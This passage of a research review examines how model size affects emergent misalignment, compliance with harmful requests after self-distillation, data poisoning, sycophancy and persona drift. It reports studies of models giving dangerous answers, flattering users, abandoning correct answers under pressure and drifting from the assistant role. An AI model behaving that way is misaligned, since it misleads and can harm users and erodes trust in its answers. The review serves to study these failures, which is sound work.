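Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between following the pattern in the prompt and answering safely. The models often wrote in their reasoning that an answer was dangerous, then gave it anyway. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to prioritise safety cut its rate of misaligned answers after examples of misconceptions from 24% to 1%, and telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41%. Larger models may be more affected simply because they are better at continuing patterns. Unlike fine-tuning on insecure code, putting insecure code in the prompt did not cause misalignment in any model tested.

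The second effect comes from training a model repeatedly on its own answers. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had models answer 20 harmful requests after adding a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to each prompt. They trained each model to give the same answers without the cue, then repeated the process with the updated model. The original models gave safe answers to all 20 requests. After this training, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31%.

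Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, the increase in compliance grew steadily with size, from slightly below zero in the smallest model to 64 percentage points in the largest. This is the cleanest of the size trends because the models share one family and one training method. However, the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their rates had less room to rise.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent requests. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, training GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests did not make it broadly misaligned.

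### Possible reasons for a size trend

If larger models are more misaligned because they are better at inferring intent, the trend should be clearest when the intent is hard to recognise. An unexplained security hole takes some expertise to spot, while advice to ignore a serious symptom is more obviously bad. Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly fit this prediction, since medical advice affected all 12 models, including the 4B one, while insecure code consistently affected only the largest. But misalignment from medical advice also increased with size, which suggests recognising intent is not the only factor. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5B, which is another reason to doubt that the inference always takes advanced reasoning.

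Another possibility is that larger models start out better aligned and so have more alignment to lose. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's models, those with higher initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code, even after accounting for size. But initial alignment did not predict the difference between copies trained on insecure and secure code (the correlation was only −0.15), so it seems to predict how much alignment a model loses from fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that safety training does not cause the vulnerability, because misalignment was stronger in versions of o3-mini without it.

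Larger models may also generalise more readily from any training data, harmful or not. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable than a narrow one, and Afonin and colleagues suggest that generalising more readily makes larger models more likely to reach it. This is plausible, but extra capacity could also help a model learn a narrow task separately, as Drake and Eberstadt's results with higher LoRA ranks suggest.

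A simpler explanation is that larger models learn more from the same amount of training. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from contaminated data more quickly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increases as the loss on the training data falls. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not clearly improve alignment without raising the loss. A large model may therefore be more misaligned after 40 steps mainly because it has fitted the data more closely.

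The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, can have as large an effect as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but the difference in alignment scores fell from 2.38 to 0.56. That difference is smaller than the average for Qwen3-30B Base, a much smaller model.

The two large comparisons also set the learning rate differently. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a rate for each open model using rules of thumb, while Domingues and colleagues used one rate for all eight of their models. Either choice could make some sizes learn more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of task progress can't be used to tell whether this happened, because it compares each checkpoint with the same model's final performance. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training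 loss would help separate susceptibility from speed of learning, but neither group did this.

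## Sycophancy: how the behaviour and its directions change with size

Assistants can be sycophantic without any harmful fine-tuning. Some studies have found more sycophancy in larger models and others have found less. Much of this contradiction arises because researchers have measured different behaviours under the same name.

### Opinions, correct answers and praise

A model can repeat the user's opinion on a question with no correct answer, such as a political one. It can also give up a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one, or praise the user excessively. One reply may combine these. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model might agree and call the user brilliant.

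Scores for these behaviours aren't comparable. On a two-choice opinion question, a model that ignores the user's opinion will still agree about half the time, so 50% is neutral. Praise has no fixed neutral point because some work deserves it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) therefore accounts for what the model is praising and how good the user's contribution is. On moral reasoning tasks, the rate of excessive praise was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two models come from different companies, so the difference isn't evidence about the effect of size.

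### Larger models and the user's opinion

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one prompt, Alice, a language researcher, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. Larger models sided with the user more often, and even base models did so.

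Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. They used 1,000 questions each on language research, philosophy and politics. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8B model to the 62B model, and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8B model. When the team removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models did not favour the answers that matched those opinions.

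The team suggests that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, a small model's low sycophancy score partly reflects poor comprehension.

They also tested 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all of these when the user gave no opinion. When the user endorsed the false sum, models of every size tended to agree. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. This almost eliminated the errors on sums in the larger models but reduced agreement on opinion questions by only 4.7% to 10.0%. The 8B model got worse and always agreed with the false sums.

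The trend did not appear in OpenAI's base models. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post, the blogger nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research. The model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, both close to chance. A reader with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. Two models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

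### Why base models gave conflicting results

Readers of the post suggested several explanations. One was that the two analyses used different measures. Perez's team had counted how often the model considered the user's answer more likely, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of that answer. A model that gives the user's answer a probability of 55% on every question would score 100% on the first measure and 55% on the second. But nostalgebraist's results hardly changed when recalculated using Perez's measure. Copying the exact ending of Anthropic's prompts also made little difference. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "base" models had been trained to imitate an assistant, but Perez said that they had not.

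Training data is a more plausible explanation, because people agree with each other more on some websites than on others. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through training, using 741 checkpoints. They inserted a verdict on a moral question as the assistant's first answer, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more likely the model was to change the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

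In OLMo-3 7B, this increase grew from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of adding data that contained instructions, well before post-training. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at the first checkpoint tested. Apertus 8B's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, but its increase stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, and the model yielded more only after supervised fine-tuning. Base models of similar size can therefore differ greatly, and the presence of instructions in the data doesn't fully explain why.

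Another source of conflict is the point at which the user speaks. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared claims placed before a question with objections raised after the model had answered. They describe a change of answer in terms of the model's lead, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely it considers its own answer than the user's:

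lead after the claim = lead before the claim − push

A lead of 3 means that the model assigns its own answer about 20 times the probability of the user's. If the user's claim has a push of 2, the lead falls to 1 and the model keeps its answer. If the lead started at 1.5, the same push would make the model switch to the user's answer.

In five families of 7B and 8B models, every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Part of this movement has little to do with deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

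When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model answered, base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. If the user instead replied with a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers.

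Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that giving in to an objection comes from post-training. This explains why studies of different behaviours traced sycophancy to different stages, but not why Perez and nostalgebraist disagree, since both put the user's opinion in the prompt.

Huang and Cai also found that many base models abandon an earlier verdict under pressure, but the researchers had written that verdict, and the models may never have favoured it. Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, which probably made its answers harder to change.

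### The role of human preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five adjusted their feedback and answers to the user's views. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

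The team analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The team also examined the preference model that scored replies during Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

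Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic before this training began. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from another model made two kinds of sycophancy less common.

Yang and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. The table gives the rates, in percent, for the base, supervised fine-tuned and final versions of each model. Social sycophancy here means validating users emotionally, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise.

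| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Giving up a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Social sycophancy | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

All three final models agreed with users' opinions more often than their base models did and gave up correct answers less often, so a single sycophancy score would hide opposite changes. In SmolLM3, most of the increase in agreement with opinions came from mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. After mid-training, SmolLM3 gave up only 24.5% of correct answers, but supervised fine-tuning raised that rate to 53.4%. Most of the increase in social sycophancy came before preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement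 with opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came from the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers.

The high rates at which base models gave up correct answers seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found base models resistant to a bare objection. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3. But Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals with reasons and citations, which may change a model's answer even when a bare objection does not.

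Feedback from users can also make an assistant much more sycophantic. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed this behaviour to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other reward signals. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but it had done well in trials with users.

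This was an update to an existing model, so training can change sycophancy sharply without changing the model's size. Harmful fine-tuning can also do this, with shifts from 0.005 to 0.438 in the EMERGE benchmark.

### Larger models and correct answers

The broadest comparison of sizes is by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one correct and one wrong option. They kept only the questions that each model could answer, then applied 13 kinds of social pressure. An expert's endorsement of the wrong option changed 55% of answers. A very sure user's endorsement changed 47%, and a very unsure user's changed 17%. Stating the user's identity without endorsing an option changed less than 1%.

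Larger instruct models changed their answers less often than smaller ones. The rank correlation between size and the rate of changed answers was −0.70 or stronger at every level of certainty, measured relative to each model's other answers. Base models showed no clear trend.

Like Yao and colleagues, the team separated the initial lead of the model's answer from the push. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the lead grew by a median of 7.68 in instruct models and 2.88 in base models. The push became slightly weaker in instruct models and slightly stronger in base models. Larger instruct models therefore kept their answers mainly because those answers had a larger lead to begin with.

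The instruct model was more robust than its base model in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters. In these small models, instruction tuning tended to add little to the lead and make the model easier to push.

Yao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 up to 70B and Qwen2.5 up to 72B, and found that the push did not decrease with size. Among the Qwen2.5 instruct models, the push was largest at 32B and 72B. The two studies therefore disagree about whether larger instruct models are less sensitive to a user's claim, even if those models change their answers less often.

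The relative weight that models gave to different sources did change with size. The smallest Qwen2.5 instruct model gave the user's claim slightly more weight than a professor's, while the largest gave the professor's claim considerably more. Instruct models above 7B also discounted an unreliable source much more heavily. Some of larger models' apparent resistance to users may therefore be better judgement about sources.

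*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models also held their position for more turns in longer conversations and reversed it less often. Post-training could weaken this resistance. When users pressed for agreement with unethical views, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B resisted for an average of 1.77 turns out of five, compared with 1.32 for the instruct version.

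Training differences can still outweigh size. In *SyPS* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was the least sensitive to social cues, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) concludes that resistance increased with size in Qwen models from 2B to 14B. Yet in three of these models, generation mattered more than the step from 4B to 7B. Qwen3-4B scored 13.09 for resistance and Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.72, but the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored only 6.42.

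A more capable model can also be more easily misled. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 of 100 problems, and the much older GPT-3.5 on none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed it 24% to 32% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model must be able to construct a plausible argument for the wrong answer to be misled by the hint. Wei and colleagues similarly suggested that a model must understand an opinion to repeat it.

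Most of the recent evidence concerns questions with correct answers, so it doesn't overturn the PaLM result for opinions.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Researchers often extract a sycophancy direction from two-choice questions, as Yang and colleagues did. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), adding such a vector, multiplied by two, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B made the model say that eating only dessert was a great idea. Subtracting the vector made it recommend a balanced diet.

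The steered reply both agreed with the user and praised the idea, although the vector came only from choices between letters. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agreement and praise have separate directions, using examples that varied each independently. A user made a claim about simple arithmetic or a fact, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply agreed or disagreed, with or without praise. The team used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion.

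At each layer, one persona vector was extracted for sycophantic agreement (with a false claim), one for genuine agreement (with a true claim) and one for praise.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was 0.07. After layer 30, they became moderately similar again. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with each of them at every layer. The same pattern appeared in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama 3.3 70B.

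The team used steering to test whether these differences affect behaviour. The table shows the change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
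| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that models can flatter without agreeing, and vice versa. A developer who suppresses one behaviour can't assume the other will also decrease. A general sycophancy vector can still affect both behaviours if it overlaps with both of their directions.

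The split between sycophantic agreement and agreement with true claims is harder to interpret. The replies differ in whether they are true, so the direction for sycophantic agreement may partly represent saying something false. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how this direction relates to honesty. Steering along it barely changed agreement with true claims, which suggests that the direction does more than make the model say false things.

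The separation also held on harder questions, though less cleanly. On a set of common misconceptions, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. The team had no natural conversations for testing praise, so that part of the result depends on compliments they inserted themselves.

Steering changed sycophancy more in Qwen3-30B than in Qwen3-4B, but this doesn't establish that size makes sycophancy easier to steer. The team used the same steering coefficient in both models, which may be a stronger push in one than in the other. Qwen3-30B is also a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than Qwen3-4B has.

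### Whether a higher rate means a clearer direction

A sycophancy direction's strength, how often it is active and how well it steers are separate quantities. Researchers therefore cannot infer that a more sycophantic model has a stronger sycophancy direction, or the reverse.

Suppose sycophantic answers have an average projection of 10 in model A and 4 in model B, and other answers average 0 in both. The persona vector is then 10 units long in A and 4 in B, so A has the stronger direction (assuming typical activations are equally long in both). If 5% of A's answers and 50% of B's are sycophantic, the average projection over all answers is 0.5 in A and 2 in B. Model B is more sycophantic and its direction is more active overall, although the direction is weaker. Neither the vector's length nor the average projection determines how much steering would change the answers, since that depends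 on the later layers.

A real model can also have a clear direction for a behaviour that it rarely shows. Before steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues' Qwen3-30B agreed with almost none of the false claims, because the team had kept only questions that the model could answer. Its direction for sycophantic agreement still separated that behaviour from genuine agreement almost perfectly in the middle layers, and steering along it worked.

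Yang and colleagues' three models show the opposite mismatch. OLMo 3 had the highest or joint-highest final rate on all three tests of sycophancy. On 20 open-ended prompts, adding the sycophancy vector raised OLMo 3's score by only 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3. Subtracting the vector lowered OLMo 3's score by 11.0 points, more than in the other two models. Adding the vector at another layer raised OLMo 3's score more, so part of the difference comes from the choice of layer.

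A direction that a probe can easily read may still steer a model poorly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which probes detected sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering with the study's direction had limited success.

The signal of sycophancy is also not always clearer in larger models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for signs in the activations that a reasoning model had committed to the user's wrong answer. These signs were strongest in Llama 8B, but within the Qwen family they were clearer at 1.5B than at 7B (6.3 versus 3.3 percentage points on the study's measure). In Falcon-H1R, which has a different design, sycophancy was easier to detect from the written text than from the activations.

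An average rate also doesn't show which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for Tülu-3 8B, after accounting for how the models behaved without pressure. Using the model's own earlier checkpoint, from the preference-training stage, removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Adding internal activations improved the predictions for some models, but the model's own earlier checkpoint remained the best predictor.

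## Whether larger models play more characters and hold the assistant less firmly

A flatterer is only one of the characters that a model can learn to imitate from its training text. If larger models can imitate more of them, the Assistant persona might matter less as models grow. The argument has four steps:

1. To predict text well, a model has to represent the kinds of people who write it or appear in it.
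2. Larger models predict text better, so they represent more kinds of people.
3. The assistant is one of these characters.
4. In a larger model, the assistant is therefore one character among more, and the model holds it less firmly.

Most of the difficulty is in the last step, which infers how firmly the model holds one character from the number of characters it plays.

### Models as simulators

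*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a language model playing a part. The model draws its characters from the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text. A short description at the start of the conversation sets the role, and the user's messages can extend or replace it.

They add that an actor studies one part in advance, whereas a model does not commit to a single character. Following an idea they credit to the writer janus, they treat the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A model says it has thought of an object, answers the user's yes-or-no questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its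 answers, so it never chose one at the start.

On this view, a model has no true voice behind its characters. But Shanahan and colleagues focus on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so their account leaves open how firmly post-training can fix one character in place.

We can express the narrowing of the range in terms of odds:

odds of a character after a message = odds before × how many times more likely the message is with that character

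Suppose a model initially gives the assistant 99 times the probability of a villain, and each user message is three times as likely in a conversation with a villain as in one with the assistant. After five messages, the villain is 243/99, or about 2.5 times, as probable as the assistant. A larger model that picks up the cues better might treat each message as ten times as likely with a villain, and the two characters would then be about equally probable after two messages.

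This sensitivity to cues is a better reason than the number of characters to expect larger models to hold the assistant character less firmly. But it should also make them faster to pick up on cues for that character, such as a request for a shortbread recipe.

### Why more characters need not mean a weaker assistant

A larger model can predict better without playing more characters, since it may know more facts or represent the same characters in more detail. The number of characters also depends on what counts as one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one artificial mind from another, reserves "persona" for a stable profile that one could recognise again, and suggests that many of the characters a model can play don't qualify.

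The number of characters a model can play does not determine how firmly it holds the assistant. Suppose a small model can play 20 characters and gives the assistant a probability of 80% at the start of a chat, while a large one can play 2,000 and gives the assistant 95%. The large model holds the assistant more firmly even though it can play more characters. *Where is the Mind?* describes post-training as keeping the other characters but shifting probability towards the assistant.

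Marks and colleagues developed the simulator idea into the persona selection model, crediting several earlier writers. Their theory explains why describing an assistant can be enough to change it. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this.

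They also report a test in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that the assistant would prefer, while its base model was usually close to even. The assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote even when it was continuing the user's message.

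This influence has limits. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it behaved like a base model, treating the line as part of a data file and continuing the file.

Marks and colleagues discuss several views of what, if anything, lies behind the assistant, and the number of characters matters differently in each:

- On the "operating system" view, the model only simulates, and all goals belong to its characters. A larger cast could then compete with the assistant directly.
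- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. The firmness of the assistant then depends on this mechanism.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. It might keep the mask on or take it off for reasons unrelated to its repertoire.

They also consider an intermediate character who plays the assistant as an actor would, and a story in which the assistant has a part. They don't think the existing evidence shows which of these views is correct.

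### Reasons to expect a firmer assistant

It is also plausible that larger models hold the assistant more firmly. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from fine-tuning data more quickly. If they also learn helpful behaviour more quickly, a given amount of post-training should establish the assistant more firmly in a larger model. A developer may also put more post-training into its largest model, since that is usually the one it most wants people to use.

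A larger model can also represent the assistant in more detail, including how it would respond to odd or hostile requests, so fewer situations would leave its behaviour undetermined. Recent training text helps with this because it contains a lot of material about earlier chatbots, which Marks and colleagues suggest later assistants may draw on.

Marks and colleagues expect very heavy post-training to make models less similar to their base versions, possibly to the point where some of their goals no longer come from any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed their theory becoming less useful, but they did not measure this.

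Comparing small and large models within a family doesn't isolate any of these effects, partly because a small model may have learned its assistant persona from a larger model used in its training.

### Four meanings of "privileged"

Whether the assistant is less privileged in larger models depends on what researchers measure. There are at least four possibilities:

- Distance: how far the default assistant's average activation lies from the average role, relative to how far apart the roles are.
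- Resistance: how often a model keeps the assistant's identity, knowledge or manner when a prompt gives it another role.
- Drift: how far a model moves from the assistant during a conversation, or how quickly an assigned role gives way to the assistant.
- Push: the weakest steering away from the assistant that makes a model stop identifying as an AI in, for example, half of its answers.

Distances have to be compared as ratios because activations differ in length between models. If the assistant lies 12 units from the average role in a small model, and a typical role lies 6 units from that average, the ratio is 2. In a large model with distances of 15 and 10, the ratio is 1.5, so the assistant stands out less even though it is further from the average role.

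Resistance is the hardest to interpret. Users often ask for role-play, and a helpful assistant goes along with it, so a model that plays a pirate on request may still hold the assistant very firmly. Danilov and colleagues found that much of the assistant stays active during role-play, which fits this reading. A model that gives up a role too early could equally be failing to follow instructions.

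### Role prompts at different sizes

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five instruct models follow prompts that conflict with being a helpful assistant. In one test, the prompt described a persona's personality, politics, ethics or attitude to risk, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how far the model's stated positions shifted. In another, the model solved mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student.

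The team also amplified the role prompt. A model gives each possible next token a score, and they calculated this score once with the role prompt and once with an ordinary assistant prompt:

new score = role score + α × (role score − assistant score)

Suppose the right answer scores 5 with the assistant prompt and 4 with the weak-student prompt, while a wrong answer scores 2 and 3.5. With the weak-student prompt alone, the model still gives the right answer, because 4 is more than 3.5. If α is 1, the right answer's score falls to 3 and the wrong answer's rises to 5, so the model gives the wrong answer.

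| Model | Shift after one persona statement | Strong student: correct | Weak student: correct | Weak student, α = 1: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 91.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.69 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.76 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 83.5% | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.83 | 89.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% |

In the three Qwen2.5 models, the effect of size on resistance to role prompts depended on the role. The larger models adopted a persona's views more readily but were worse at playing a weak student. The difference between the weak student and the other student they played shrank from 3 percentage points at 7B to half a point at 32B.

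The amplified results show that these models could play a weak student much more convincingly than they did without amplification. Damage from amplification does not fully explain this, since the strong student's accuracy hardly fell in the Qwen models at the same setting. Something usually kept the models from playing the weak student this well, possibly their training to get mathematics right rather than the assistant's character as a whole. A fixed amount of amplification did not work steadily better or worse as the Qwen models got larger.

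Other model families behaved differently. OLMo 3.1 32B is the same size as the largest Qwen model, but it answered only 19% of the problems correctly when playing a weak student. Llama 3.1 8B responded to a persona statement as strongly as Qwen2.5 32B did.

Other research also found that personas affect reasoning less than style. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, personas had a large effect on instruction following at every size, but their effect on reasoning shrank as the models grew. *Principled Personas* (2025) concludes that increasing model size alone doesn't reliably make task performance match a persona's attributes, such as education or specialisation.

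### Separating two prompted personas

The clearest increase with size comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Persona Lenses*, Shin (2026) showed these models screenshots of web pages and asked them to predict where a particular person would look. Each person had two versions, identical except that one was passionate about a subject, such as sports, and the other was averse to it. The measure is the passionate version's share of predicted viewing time on that subject's section, minus the averse version's share.

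For sports, the difference was 7.6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 4B, 19.1 in Qwen3.5 9B and 29.6 in Qwen3-VL 32B. For finance, it rose from 1.9 points at 4B to 30.8 at 32B. The 9B model belongs to a newer generation, so the 4B and 32B models are better for comparing sizes.

Part of the increase may come from reading labels, since the 32B model's effect fell by about 70% when Shin removed the names of the subjects from the pages. The smaller model also seems to contain more information about these people than its predictions showed. When it first wrote a note about what the person would look at, it separated the two versions about as well as the 32B model did without a note.

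Training had a similar effect. Shin used reinforcement learning to reward the 4B model for following a persona's interests on subjects other than fashion and travel. On fashion and travel, the trained 4B model separated the personas by 36.9 and 26.4 points, compared with 36.6 and 21.2 for the 32B model without this training. Greater size therefore made the model use a persona description more fully without help, rather than adding characters that the small model lacked.

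The experiment doesn't test how firmly a model holds the assistant persona either, because it compares two assigned personas with each other. A model could separate them sharply and still return to the assistant persona as soon as the task ended.

### Drift at different sizes

Two studies measured drift in models of several sizes, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model, with no assigned persona, discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists wrote to study how people become close. The team used personality questionnaires to track changes in nine models, including Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B and Qwen2 at 7B and 72B. They concluded that larger models drifted more, and that size mattered at least as much as model family.

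This drift apparently involved the larger models answering more often as if they had lived a human life. The main topics of their answers included childhood, mothers and embarrassing memories, and none were about being an AI, whereas two of the small models' ten main topics were. However, the only model above 100 billion parameters was Llama 3.1 405B.

In this design, a larger model also has a larger conversation partner. If larger models respond more to what their partner has just written, they could lead each other further from the assistant persona than a human user would.

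Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, instead assigned characters to models and measured how long the models stayed in character. They used eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The team cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

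The characters faded in every model, and the model's default behaviour replaced them. This happened faster when users asked for ordinary help. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave an in-character answer to a question about hurting someone, but refused after 102 rounds. By the end, the characters' answers had 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished them from the same model's answers without a role. This is good evidence that the assistant is privileged in models of all the sizes tested.

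Larger models stayed in character better. The study compared small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Nemotron, and counted Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third, larger size. Answers to questions about the character declined in quality, but the decline was about 18 points smaller with each step up in size (95% confidence interval 13 to 23).

The size comparison is weaker than it looks from this interval. Google has not disclosed Gemini's size. The larger Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters than the smaller one, and the two Nemotron models come from different Llama releases. Gemma 3, at 4B and 27B, is the only straightforward pair.

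The two studies differ on whether larger models are more stable, but both results could mean that larger models hold the assistant less firmly. The larger models moved further from their usual behaviour when they had no role, and were slower to return to it when they had one.

Another explanation is that larger models follow the text they are given more closely. The personal questions invited answers about a human life, and the role prompts told the model to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found a result that favours this explanation. When playing a character, larger models lost less of their usual ability to follow instructions, and their refusals of harmful requests stayed closer to normal. They also stayed in character for longer, so they can't have done this by dropping the role. They seem to have combined it with more of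 the assistant's behaviour.

Training also affects how long a role lasts. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to their assigned personas over conversations of 10 to 60 utterances than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. A difference between a small and a large model could therefore come from how their developers trained them for long conversations.

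There is moderate evidence that larger models express an assigned character's views and manner more fully and for longer. The evidence that they hold the assistant less firmly is much weaker. It comes mainly from the conversations between copies of the same model, and the weak-student results for Qwen2.5 suggest the opposite.

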